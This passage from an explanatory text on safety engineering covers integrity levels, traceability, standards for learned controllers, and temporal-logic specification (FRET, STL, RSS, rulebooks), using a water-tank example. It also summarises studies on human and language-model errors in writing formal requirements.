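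HSE also wants protection to be independent of the control system. The trip needs its own sensor, since a shared one stuck at 8.5 m would disable both the controller and its protection. It needs its own valve as well, because a valve built to adjust flow may not shut it off reliably.

The last entry in the table is a safety integrity level, or SIL, which specifies how reliably the device must perform its function. IEC 61508 defines four levels. It uses one measure for devices that have to act at most once a year and another for devices that act more often.

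| Level | Low demand: chance of failing when needed | High demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose the waterworks will tolerate one overflow in 1,000 years. HSE does not let a plant claim that its ordinary control system has a dangerous failure less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. If every such failure sends the water to 9 m, the trip may fail at most once in every 88 times the water reaches that level, which falls within SIL 1.

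An AI controller can change this result. The same HSE guidance, written while parts of IEC 61508 were still drafts, describes a learning system in direct control of a process as "novel" and calls for an adequate assessment of its risks. Operators also need evidence for the failure rate they claim, such as operating experience from a similar application. Suppose a new learned controller lets the water reach 9 m once a month. The trip is now in high-demand operation. Keeping overflows to one in 1,000 years requires a dangerous failure rate of no more than about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which means SIL 2, so the waterworks would have to buy a better trip because the new controller is less predictable.

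These calculations apply mainly to hardware that wears out at random. A wrong requirement or a software fault produces the same failure every time the triggering conditions occur, and Lundteigen notes that engineers cannot always include such faults in a reliability figure. For software, a SIL is therefore largely a list of development methods, which become stricter at each level. Nobody has shown by measurement that software written with those methods fails at the rate in the table.

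### Traceability

Engineers keep all these statements connected by recording which one each comes from. For the tank, one chain runs like this:

1. Loss: injury in a flooded pump room.
2. Hazard: the water reaches 10 m.
3. Unsafe command: the controller goes on filling after the level reaches 9 m.
4. Constraint: it must command the inlet shut within 2 seconds.
5. Specification: when the reading has been 9 m or more for 2 seconds, send the shut command.
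6. Code: the lines that compare the reading with 9 and start a timer.
7. Test: start at 8.9 m with the inlet fully open and no demand. The controller passes if the command arrives on time and the water peaks at no more than 9.6 m.

A reviewer can follow the chain down to find requirements that nobody has tested, and a programmer who wants to remove an odd-looking timer can follow it up to find out what the timer is for. Traceability also helps when the plant changes. If the waterworks fits the 1.2 m³/s pump, an engineer can look up every constraint that relied on the old flow and repeat its tests. The test in step 7 would then fail before customers or staff were harmed.

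The scenarios provide further tests. For the stuck sensor, a tester freezes one reading at 8.5 m, keeps the water rising, and checks that the second sensor triggers the shut command.

### Why learned components strain these methods

A learned controller lacks step 6 of that chain, because a neural network contains no line of code that compares the reading with 9. Its response to high water comes from the same weights as its response to every other level, so retraining it to correct one mistake may change its behaviour elsewhere. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British professional body for engineers, warns that the rules a system learns may not match the way people think about the problem. It can then be hard to explain why the system acted as it did, or to notice a missing case.

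Test results can still link the requirement to the controller's behaviour, but much more depends on them. A reviewer who reads the comparison with 9 in ordinary code knows how it will treat 9.01 m and 9.4 m, but a test of a neural network at 9.01 m does not by itself prove how the network will behave at 9.4 m. IET doubts that testing alone can demonstrate even the failure rates in existing standards. To show with 95% confidence that a controller fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, engineers would need about 300,000 hours of representative operation without such a failure, or 34 years on one tank. A simulator can produce those hours faster, but they count as evidence only to the extent that the simulator resembles the plant.

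A second difficulty is that nobody can list every operating condition a vehicle will meet on the road, whereas an analyst can list most of what happens to a water tank. IET gives the example of a requirement that a vehicle must not pass a red light. The requirement does not cover a broken signal or a police officer waving traffic through, although it seems complete. Conventional software has the same problem, but the gaps are harder to find with learned components because engineers tend to use these components for tasks whose rules they could not write out, such as recognising a pedestrian.

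The training data then become part of the specification. If the waterworks trains a policy on its own records, the data will contain thousands of hours near 6 m and perhaps none above 9 m, because the operators did their job well. The policy will learn least about the situations where mistakes matter most. IET advises engineers to write the high-level requirements first and collect data to match them. Deriving the requirements from the company's existing data would leave the dangerous cases out of the requirements too.

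Safety engineers have faced a similar problem before. Until the 1980s, protective systems used electromechanical relays, and Lundteigen recounts why many professionals opposed replacing them with software. They objected that software was hard to understand and verify, that its faults could stay hidden for years, that people could change it too easily, and that there was no accepted way to develop it for safety. These objections all apply to neural networks today. The industry responded with the disciplined development process that became IEC 61508, so a comparable process for AI may be possible. But that process relies on engineers reading and reviewing the program at each stage, which they cannot do with a trained network.

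### How standards bodies have responded

The car industry had already encountered systems that cause harm without a fault. A camera-based braking system can miss a pedestrian in low sun even though its hardware and software work as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Developers who follow it look for conditions in which the function is inadequate and work to reduce both known and unknown hazardous situations. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this approach and the existing standard for faults in vehicle electronics to AI components, including their training data.

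In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach "learning assurance". In its March 2024 concept paper, EASA asks applicants to define the conditions in which a learned component will operate and to show that the data cover those conditions completely and representatively. A reviewer who cannot trace a requirement to code can then at least trace it to a set of data and check whether the data include high water or a landing on one leg. A network can still learn the wrong rule from good examples.

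A more cautious response is to keep the learned component out of the safety function. IET expects that engineers will often need a rule-based protective layer around the AI to stop it from acting outside safe limits. The tank's trip is such a layer. Engineers can trace its single requirement to a few lines of logic, so safety does not depend on being able to explain the AI controller. This works less well where no simple rule describes the danger. A level of 9 m is easy to detect, but a protective layer for a car has to locate pedestrians, which may require another neural network.

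ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report from January 2024, allows for both AI that carries out part of a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control. When IET wrote its guidance, the standards bodies had approved a project to turn the report into requirements, with publication planned for 2026. IET found no general agreement at the time on what would count as sufficient assurance.

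### What the cybersecurity agencies advise

In December 2025, CISA and its partners, including the Australian Signals Directorate, published advice for infrastructure owners. Their firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and because a language model can fabricate plausible but false information that misleads operators. They report that predictive models are currently used close to the equipment, while language models are used mostly in business systems, on data exported from the plant.

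The agencies are less strict about AI in general. CISA advises owners to limit active control by AI when no person takes part in the decision. The agencies do not rule out such control, so the learned policy that operates the valves at the ENEOS plant could be compatible with their advice if its owner can justify it.

Human oversight of the tank would work for some decisions but not others. An operator can easily approve a new setpoint an hour before it takes effect. But when the water reaches 9 m with the inlet fully open, the tank will overflow in 20 seconds and the valve needs up to 10 of them to close, leaving the operator as little as 10 seconds to notice the alarm, understand it and act. HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to take the correct action in 1 of 10 cases, and accepts 1 in 100 only where the alarms, instructions and training are exceptionally good. Neither figure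 allows for so little time. CISA warns that trouble can escalate before operators become aware of it. It also expects people who rely on AI to lose the skills they need for manual control, so an operator may be least able to take over after years in which the AI worked well.

The guidance therefore also recommends failsafes. Owners should set thresholds at which the plant goes back to conventional automation or manual control, plan how to bypass or replace the AI, and add its possible failures to their existing safety procedures. CISA leaves the thresholds to the owners. If the waterworks set its threshold at 8 m, a conventional controller would take over with at least 40 seconds left before an overflow, four times as long as the valve needs to close.

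All of this advice is voluntary. CISA also concedes that international AI standards are largely written for office computing and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards of industrial plants. Owners who want to follow the advice will find few requirements specific enough to test a system against.

### Paperwork without safety

A common criticism of safety standards is that a company can comply with them on paper and still build a dangerous system. Every link in the tank's chain could be in order even though the list of hazards leaves out the inspectors. Verification also missed the faulty requirements in the aircraft engine software that Atherton studied. Certificates can mislead in a similar way. HSE points out that suppliers now quote integrity levels for individual devices, but buyers still have to show that the complete safety function, from sensor to valve, achieves the level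 they need.

Leveson and Thomas blame much of this on timing. Companies often separate safety work from design and use it to justify a finished product. By the time the safety team finds a design flaw, it may be too late to fix. They recommend starting STPA while the design is still a sketch, so that its results can change what the engineers build. For example, moving the inspectors' platform above 4.5 m costs much less before the concrete is poured.

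The criticism is fair where documents are the only product. But IEC 61508 also requires work on the equipment, which is harder to fake with careful writing. Staff have to test each safety function at regular intervals, record its failures, and replace parts or test more often if it performs worse than the design assumed. By HSE's rule of thumb, a trip that has to act about once in 11 years needs a full test roughly every year, under conditions as close as possible to a real emergency. A valve that has stiffened and takes 25 seconds to close will fail that test even if its paperwork is complete.

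## Stating requirements in temporal logic

Suppose a manager at the waterworks writes the requirement "if the level gets high, bring it down quickly". Most people would understand the aim, but an engineer could not test a controller against the sentence, because it leaves several questions open:

- What level counts as high, and does a splash lasting one second count?
- How far must the water come down, and may it rise again straight away?
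- How many seconds does "quickly" allow, and when does the clock start?
- Does the rule apply during an inspection or while someone repairs the sensor?
- What should happen when nobody is drawing water? The controller can shut the inlet, but it has no drain to open.

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for conditions that extend over time. Someone who writes a requirement as a formula has to answer most of these questions, and a computer can then check a recording of the tank against the formula. But few engineers write such formulas fluently, so some tools let them start with a restricted form of English.

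### Structured English

NASA's Ames Research Center develops one such tool, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET). The user types a requirement in a restricted English called FRETISH, and the tool splits the sentence into six fields and translates it into a formula (Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues, *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*, 2020). The entries in the last column form the sentence for the tank.

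| Field | What it settles | Entry for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The operating mode in which the rule applies | In normal filling mode, |
| Condition | What triggers the rule | whenever level ≥ 8 |
| Component | Which part of the system must comply | the controller |
| Shall | That this is an obligation | shall |
| Timing | When the response must come | within 120 seconds |
| Response | What must then be true | satisfy level ≤ 7 |

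A NASA tutorial uses questions to show users how to fill in the fields. Its example is a rule that an autopilot must maintain altitude when the pilot selects that function. The questions are what the system should achieve, which part of the flight the rule applies to, and what triggers it.

Only the component, "shall" and the response are required. If the user leaves out the scope, the rule always applies, and if they leave out the timing, it defaults to "eventually", which would let the controller take a year to lower the water. FRET therefore shows its interpretation in ordinary English and as a diagram. It also has a simulator in which users can change the signals and see when the requirement becomes true or false.

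In FRET, even small words have fixed meanings. "Upon" triggers the response only when a condition becomes true, while "whenever" triggers it at every moment the condition is true. With "upon level ≥ 9 the controller shall immediately command the inlet shut", the controller must send the command when the water reaches 9 m, but could reopen the inlet a second later. With "whenever", it must keep sending the command while the water is at or above 9 m. FRET originally had only the first meaning, and *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) added the second.

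The same researchers tried FRET on 21 requirements from the aerospace company RTX for a system that helps aircraft taxi, take off and land autonomously. They could express all 21, but needed about 30 hours of discussion over several months to confirm that the formulas matched what the company meant. RTX's engineers found the language quick to learn, but warned that conditions and modes are subtler than a beginner would expect. Structured English thus spares engineers from writing logic by hand, but they still have to understand the logic.

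### Linear temporal logic

The formulas FRET produces build on linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes a system as a sequence of steps. At each step, simple statements such as "the level is high" or "the inlet is shut" are true or false. LTL combines these statements using "not", "and", "or" and "if … then", and adds operators for time. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) gives the standard definitions.

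| Operator | True when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Always: G p | p is true now and at every later step | G (the tank is not overflowing) |
| Eventually: F p | p is true now or at some later step | F (the level is at its setpoint) |
| Until: p U q | q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that | (inlet shut) U (everyone has left the tank) |

Combining operators allows finer distinctions. GF (level at setpoint) means the level keeps returning to the setpoint, however often it leaves. FG (level at setpoint) means the level eventually reaches the setpoint and stays there for good.

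LTL's "until" is stricter than the everyday word because it requires the second condition to come true at some point. If an inspection never ended, the example in the table would be false even if the inlet stayed shut forever. FRET's "until" does not require the second condition to come true, so it suits a rule that should stay in force as long as people are inside.

The manager's sentence now becomes G (high → F low), where the arrow means "if … then". This specifies when the rule applies, but "eventually" has no deadline. No finite recording could show that a controller had broken the rule, because the water might still come down after the recording ended.

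### Deadlines and margins

Maler and Nickovic introduced signal temporal logic (STL) in 2004. It replaces LTL's simple statements with conditions on measured quantities, and lets the writer attach a time interval to each operator. With L for the level in metres and time in seconds, the requirement for the tank reads

G (2 ≤ L ≤ 9) ∧ G (L ≥ 8 → F[0,120] L ≤ 7)

where ∧ means "and". The first clause keeps the water in its operating band. The second requires that whenever the level is 8 m or more, it is 7 m or less at some moment within the next 120 seconds. Many other rules have the shape "whenever A, then B within a given time". For example, *ProbGuard* (2025) uses it to encode traffic laws for self-driving cars.

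Besides true or false, STL gives each recording a robustness value, which is positive when the recording satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it. A larger positive value means the recording satisfies the formula by a wider margin. The calculation starts from the distance to each limit, so "L ≤ 9" has the value 9 − L. "Not" reverses the sign. "And" takes the smaller of two values and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value over its interval and "eventually" takes the largest. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so its value is the larger of the values of "not A" and "B".

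Suppose the sensor records 6.0, 7.5, 8.6, 8.2 and 6.8 m at intervals of 60 seconds.

| Time (s) | L (m) | Band: smaller of L − 2 and 9 − L | Not high: 8 − L | Lowered: largest 7 − L in the next 120 s | Second clause: larger of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 60 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 120 | 8.6 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 180 | 8.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
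| 240 | 6.8 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The smallest value for the band is 0.4 m, at the peak of 8.6 m. The smallest for the second clause is 0.2 m, the distance by which the water ended below its target. Both clauses must hold, so the robustness value of the whole formula is the smaller of the two, 0.2 m. The recording would still pass if every reading were wrong by less than 0.2 m. If the sensor had been reading 0.3 m too low, the final level would really have been 7.1 m, above the target.

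The value of 0.2 measures only height. The reading of 6.8 m came exactly 120 seconds after the reading of 8.6 m, so the controller had no time to spare. Tumova and her co-authors mention a separate measure, temporal robustness, for such delays. Neither measure covers what the water did between readings. When a formula mixes units, engineers also have to put the values on a common scale before comparing them. For example, if they add a limit on pump power, they can't meaningfully take the smaller of 0.2 m and 3 kW until they have scaled both.

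Writing the formula also exposes the manager's last open question. A controller that shuts the inlet at 8 m still depends on customers to lower the water level. Up to 5 m³ can enter while the valve closes, and the tank must lose a net 10 m³ to fall by a metre. Customers must therefore draw 15 m³ in 120 seconds, an average of 0.125 m³/s. At night they may draw much less, and then no controller could satisfy the second clause.

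The waterworks could fit a drain, or it could write the assumption about demand into the requirement. With d for the outflow in m³/s, the second clause becomes

G ((L ≥ 8 ∧ G[0,120] d ≥ 0.125) → F[0,120] L ≤ 7)

This version no longer requires the level to fall when demand is low. The first clause still applies at those times, and a controller that shuts the inlet at 8 m meets that clause's upper limit because the water then peaks at 8.5 m.

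### Turning "keep a safe distance" into a formula

Driving rules are harder to formalise than the tank's because other people's actions affect whether a car is safe. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), all at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They accepted that no car can rule out every accident, since a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop other cars from hitting it. RSS therefore aims to ensure that a car never causes one.

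One of its five rules is "Do not hit someone from behind". To make this precise, Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues consider a worst case in which the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car takes a moment to respond, during which it may still be accelerating, and then brakes at a guaranteed minimum rate until it stops. The gap is safe if the cars do not collide even then.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
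|---|---|---|
| v_r, v_f | Speeds of the rear and front cars | 20 m/s each (72 km/h) |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| a | Greatest acceleration of the rear car while it responds | 2 m/s² |
| b_min | Weakest braking the rear car will apply | 4 m/s² |
| b_max | Hardest braking the front car will apply | 8 m/s² |

The minimum safe gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

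or zero if the result is negative. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers while it responds. The third is the distance it then needs to stop, from a speed that may have risen. The last is the front car's stopping distance, which adds to the space available. With the example values, the gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.4 m. If the response time is 1.5 s, it is 30 + 2.25 + 66.125 − 25 = 73.4 m. The extra second costs 33 m, of which 11 m comes from starting to brake at a higher speed.

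Under RSS, a gap below d is dangerous but does not yet break the rule, because another car may have cut in. For the first ρ seconds after the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car may accelerate at no more than a. After that, it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it must not set off until the gap is safe. Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues prove that a car that always responds this way never hits the car in front, provided that the front car never reverses or brakes harder than b_max.

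Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos (2020), in *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules*, translated the rules into STL. For a single lane and a moving car, with x for the car's acceleration, the response after a gap becomes unsafe is in outline

(safe R[0,ρ) x ≤ 2) ∧ (safe R[ρ,∞) x ≤ −4)

The operator R, called "release", keeps a duty in force until the condition before it comes true. Unlike LTL's "until", it does not require that condition ever to come true. Hekmatnejad and his colleagues had to modify the standard operator so that regaining a safe gap during the response time also cancels the later duty to brake. Their full formula also covers sideways distance, and treats a situation as dangerous only when both the gap and the sideways distance are unsafe.

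### Who chooses the numbers

The safe gap depends heavily on values that the rear car cannot measure. The table starts from the example with a response time of 0.5 s and changes one value at a time.

| Change | Safe gap at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| The front car can brake at 9.8 m/s² | 45.0 m |
| The front car can stop instantly | 65.4 m |
| The rear car can brake at only 2 m/s² | 95.5 m |

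The original gap is about what the two-second rule would give. A car that kept 95 m clear would be safer in theory, but Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues warn that very defensive driving confuses other drivers and blocks traffic. They conclude that regulators should set the parameters, with different values for human and automated drivers and for wet or icy roads. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) calls RSS's distinction between assertive and aggressive driving fundamentally social, because it depends on what a given society accepts. Regulators would therefore still have to decide how much risk and delay to accept, even though the formula for the gap can come from physics.

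In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, part of a joint project with Intel to check and improve RSS, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) question whether anyone can choose values that are both safe and practical. They note that most cars cannot brake harder than about 9.8 m/s², but some owners fit better brakes and tyres, so any limit will occasionally be wrong. The rear car's braking is also uncertain. It is weaker when the brakes are wet or overheated, on a downhill slope, and in a bend, which uses up some of the tyres' grip. A single worst-case value for all conditions would produce a car that few people wanted to use.

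Koopman and his co-authors also found a case that the original formula does not cover, and they added a term for it. The original formula compares where the two cars come to rest, which works when the rear car has the weaker brakes. Suppose the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s², with everything else as in the example. The formula then gives a safe gap of zero, because the rear car needs much less room to stop. But the rear car closes in by 1.9 m before its better brakes take effect, so it would hit a car 1 m ahead.

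For the uncertain parameters, they propose dividing the driving conditions into many narrow sets, such as dry and level or icy and downhill, and proving safety separately within each. The car can then keep a short gap on a good road. The proof still cannot establish whether the car has correctly recognised the current conditions, but that is a more manageable question than how well every car can brake on every road. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a machine-checked proof of RSS for cars travelling one behind the other, which also depends on its assumptions about braking.

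### When requirements conflict

Requirements that are sensible separately can conflict. In the tank with two level sensors, either sensor can shut the inlet when it reads 9 m or more. Suppose the waterworks adds a rule that either sensor can open the inlet when it reads 2.5 m or less. If one sensor sticks at 9.2 m while the water falls to 2.5 m, the controller has to shut the inlet and open it at the same time. A formula that joins the rules with "and" is then false whatever the controller does, so it doesn't help the controller choose between opening and shutting the inlet.

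Designers can avoid some conflicts by choosing rules that can all be obeyed at once. RSS treats each neighbouring car separately, and each one only places an upper limit on acceleration, so the car obeys all the limits by obeying the lowest. Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues point out that this would fail if they also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, because the car in front might be braking.

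A single rule can also become impossible to follow. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020), which uses a logic of obligations, considers a car that, through no fault of its own, can no longer avoid hitting the car in front. The duty not to hit anyone from behind is then useless to a designer, since no controller could fulfil it. The paper replaces it with a duty not to deliberately cause such a collision, which no longer binds the car once a collision is inevitable. This rule is fairer, but it doesn't specify what the car should do in the last second before impact.

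*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) presents an alternative developed for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. Each rule scores a possible outcome, with zero for full compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. A speed-limit rule, for example, can count the seconds spent above the limit. A rulebook then ranks the rules. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates some higher-ranked rule less. Designers can leave two rules unranked if they do not mind which prevails.

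In the simplest case, an obstacle appears in a car's lane too late for the car to stop, and the only way around the obstacle is across a double line. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line, so the car crosses it.

Censi and colleagues then tested a harder version, in which they fed nuTonomy's planning software false data showing two vehicles about 12 m ahead of its car, one in each lane, approaching at 1 m/s. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could slow by at most 3.5 m/s², so it needed nearly 13 m to stop. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where the car had more distance to slow down before impact. When the rulebook gave priority to avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault over those that others caused, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way.

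The second rulebook therefore accepted a faster impact to avoid being at fault. Many people would object to that choice, but because the ranking makes it explicit, they can object before the car is on the road. Censi and colleagues think national regulations should settle such priorities after public debate, instead of leaving them to engineers. They regard the order of all the groups of rules as open to discussion, except that human safety comes first.

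Under strict ranking, no benefit under a lower rule can outweigh any loss under a higher one, so a trivial improvement in a high-ranked score can justify a large sacrifice under lower-ranked rules. Designers can limit this problem by giving small violations a score of zero. The number of rules is another difficulty. NuTonomy's software used about 15 for driving in a limited area, and Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

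### What temporal logic expresses badly

STL suits the tank because a sensor measures the level in metres. A rule for a car might require it to drive below 5 m/s whenever a pedestrian is within 20 m. STL can express the speed and distance limits, but it does not define "pedestrian". Another component, usually a neural network, has to determine whether simple statements such as "a pedestrian is within 20 m" are true at each moment. If the network misses someone, the car can hit that person and still satisfy the formula according to its own records.

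One of RTX's requirements uses separate symbols for the system's estimate and the true value, much like Ladkin's "sensed-" prefix, and states that the two must be equal under ideal conditions. A tester can check this in a simulator, where the true value is available, but the car or aircraft cannot check it in operation. "Ideal conditions" also needs a definition.

LTL and STL formulas apply to one recorded behaviour at a time, so they cannot express a requirement about many, such as "detect 99% of obstructions on the runway". Extended logics add an operator for the probability that a condition holds, and the writer must place it carefully. For the trip that may fail at most once in every 88 times the water reaches 9 m, the right wording is "whenever the water reaches 9 m, with probability at least 0.989 the inflow stops within 12 seconds". A trip that never worked would satisfy the wording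 "in any week, with probability at least 0.989, if the water reaches 9 m then the inflow stops within 12 seconds". The water reaches 9 m only about once in 11 years, so in more than 99% of weeks it stays below that level and the if-then statement is true whether or not the trip works. Mavridou and colleagues designed FRET's probability field to avoid this error by attaching the probability to the response alone.

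The researchers could express 334 of 391 probabilistic requirements (85%) from published work and the RTX project in FRET. Most of the others involved time limits that FRET does not support, such as "between 0.5 and 2 time units". The figure probably overstates how much of ordinary engineering the language covers, because the researchers had excluded properties that need a different kind of logic. To check a probability in a formula, engineers also need a model of how often sensors fail or obstructions occur, and the result is only as reliable as that model.

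The most serious limitation of formulas, which hazard analysis shares, is that they cover only the harms someone thought to include. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, argue that formal specifications can define a robot's behaviour more expressively and concisely than reward functions or demonstrations. This is an advantage for requirements that people have already identified, but it does not help them identify more. The tank's formula, for example, has no term for an inspector. If the controller raises the water from 4 m to 7 m during an inspection and holds it there, the water submerges the inspectors' platform at 4.5 m. The controller still satisfies both clauses, with a robustness value of 1 m, five times that of the earlier recording.

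## Errors in turning intentions into formulas

An engineer who knows about a hazard can still write the wrong formula for it. The tank's rule for high water, G (L ≥ 8 → F[0,120] L ≤ 7), begins with G, the "always" operator. If the engineer leaves it out, the formula is still well-formed but applies only to the first moment of a recording. A tank that starts at 6 m then satisfies the formula no matter how high the water rises later.

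Supporters of formal methods often say that people can check formulas for mistakes because each symbol has a fixed meaning, unlike the weights of a neural network. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) looked for evidence of this and found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal-logic specifications understandable to people. No paper had tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors.

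### Reading formulas

Siu and colleagues then tested it on 62 adults, some of whom knew formal methods. Each participant saw a map for a game of capture the flag, in which the blue team has to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into stationary red players. The participant also saw a set of STL rules for the blue team's movements, and had to decide whether every route the rules allow wins, some allowed route loses, or no route can satisfy the rules. Each participant judged 30 cases and earned $0.67 for every correct answer. Some cases showed the rules as a bare formula, some as indented English and some as a decision tree.

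On average, participants judged 45% of the cases correctly. Approving every specification without reading it would have scored about 50%, because half were valid. Participants usually approved both the rules that worked and the rules that let the blue team lose, and approving a bad rule is more dangerous than rejecting a good one. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking once they had found one winning route. Participants preferred the English version, but it did not make them significantly more accurate, so unfamiliar symbols cannot be the only difficulty.

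Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tried active learning as a remedy, a teaching method in which students work with the material instead of only reading it. Their 55 participants each judged ten specifications in a similar game, with only two possible answers. Before answering, two of the three groups had to draw routes that obeyed the rules, either three winning routes to approve a specification or one losing route to reject it. For one of these two groups, software checked whether each route obeyed the rules.

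| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Draw routes | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Draw routes that software checks | 67% | 40 minutes |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The differences in accuracy between the groups were not statistically significant, although groups of 16 to 18 people are too small to rule out a modest benefit. The drawings suggest why the exercise helped so little. People who wrongly approved a faulty specification had often drawn three winning routes that obeyed the rules, but this did not show that every route the rules allowed would win. One participant used a better strategy, which was to imagine that the robot was trying to get caught and check whether the rules allowed it.

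### Writing formulas

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2023) asked people who had already learned some LTL to translate short English sentences into LTL and short formulas into English. The project began after two of the researchers attended a talk on robot planning where the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL and nobody in a fairly knowledgeable audience noticed.

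| Participants | Wrong when writing LTL | Wrong when reading LTL |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students on a logic course | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers who had used or studied LTL | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 47% | 24% |

Everyone made more mistakes when writing formulas, the task that produces a specification. The most common mistake was to leave out an "always", as in the tank example above. Another was to assume that things stay as they are unless the formula requires a change. Someone who wants the inlet to shut and stay shut might write F (inlet shut), which lets it open again a second later.

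Greenman and colleagues also found mistakes with "until". They often saw the formula G (red) U (not red), apparently meant to say that a red light stays on until it goes off. But G requires the light to stay on forever, so a light that starts on can never satisfy the formula. The same mistake for the tank gives G (inlet shut) U (everyone has left). If anyone is inside at the start, the inlet must stay shut forever, and the customers eventually run out of water. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates another misreading, in which people take "x until y" to mean that x must stop when y begins. LTL allows x to continue.

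Some mistakes come from ambiguous English. Given the phrase "Blue will turn on", some students wrote that the blue light must be off at first, and the researchers accepted this as a reasonable reading. *ReasonSTL* (2026), which trains a language model to translate requirements into STL, addresses the same ambiguity in "rises above". It treats the phrase as describing a level unless the requirement explicitly describes a crossing. The difference matters if the waterworks writes "when the water rises above 9 m, shut the inlet", and the controller restarts after a power cut with the water at 9.2 m. If the formula refers to a crossing, it doesn't require the controller to shut the inlet, because the water has not crossed 9 m since the restart.

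### What the studies say about engineers

Most of the participants were not engineers, and none worked on a system they knew. The best evidence about experts comes from a follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. In it, 24 people at or connected with a research symposium on temporal logic, including some leading researchers, answered questions. About a third of their formulas were wrong (32 of 95). The questions were harder than in the earlier study because they also covered a variant of LTL for recordings that end.

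The follow-up also shows how much groups can differ. On nearly the same LTL test as in the earlier study, students on a course about self-programming agents got 92% of answers right, while students on an embedded-systems course got 64% (calculated from the published counts). Both groups had recently had a lecture on LTL, so the gap is probably due more to their backgrounds and motivation than to the lecture.

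In Siu's experiment, the 13 participants who knew formal methods well were very confident, and no less so when they were wrong. Participants who were more familiar with formal methods did score somewhat higher. But Siu and colleagues point out that experts seldom check specifications by hand, and suggest that they might need different training, perhaps more like that of auditors, whose work includes finding cases that break the rules. They also cite earlier experiments by Vinter on another formal language, in which years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did.

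Working engineers also have more time and help. Hurley's participants spent two to four minutes on each specification, while the team that tried FRET on RTX's requirements needed nearly an hour and a half of discussion for each. Engineers can also run simulations, ask colleagues and draw on their knowledge of the plant. We therefore can't infer a professional team's error rate from these studies, but they do give good reason not to assume that a specification is right just because a competent person has read and approved it.

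### Language models as translators

An engineer who finds formulas difficult can ask a language model to write them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing safe behaviour for agents built on language models, and calls specification "the bottleneck". Its main evidence is that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from English into a planning language had the right meaning.

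In PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), a user describes a starting situation, the possible actions and a goal, and planning software works out the steps. *Planetarium* (2024) tested how well OpenAI's GPT-4o and other models write these descriptions. GPT-4o's descriptions looked valid 94.4% of the time but were correct only 24.8% of the time, so nearly three quarters of those that looked valid were wrong. A grammar check alone would not have caught these errors.

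This is weak evidence about a tank or an aircraft in 2026, because GPT-4o is more than two years old and *Planetarium* covers three simple domains, including one about stacking blocks. It also leaves out problems with times or measured quantities, which are what STL is for. Newer models still make mistakes in STL. In *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 translated instructions at several levels of difficulty and made errors at every level analysed. But that result does not show how often a current model would mistranslate a plant's requirements.

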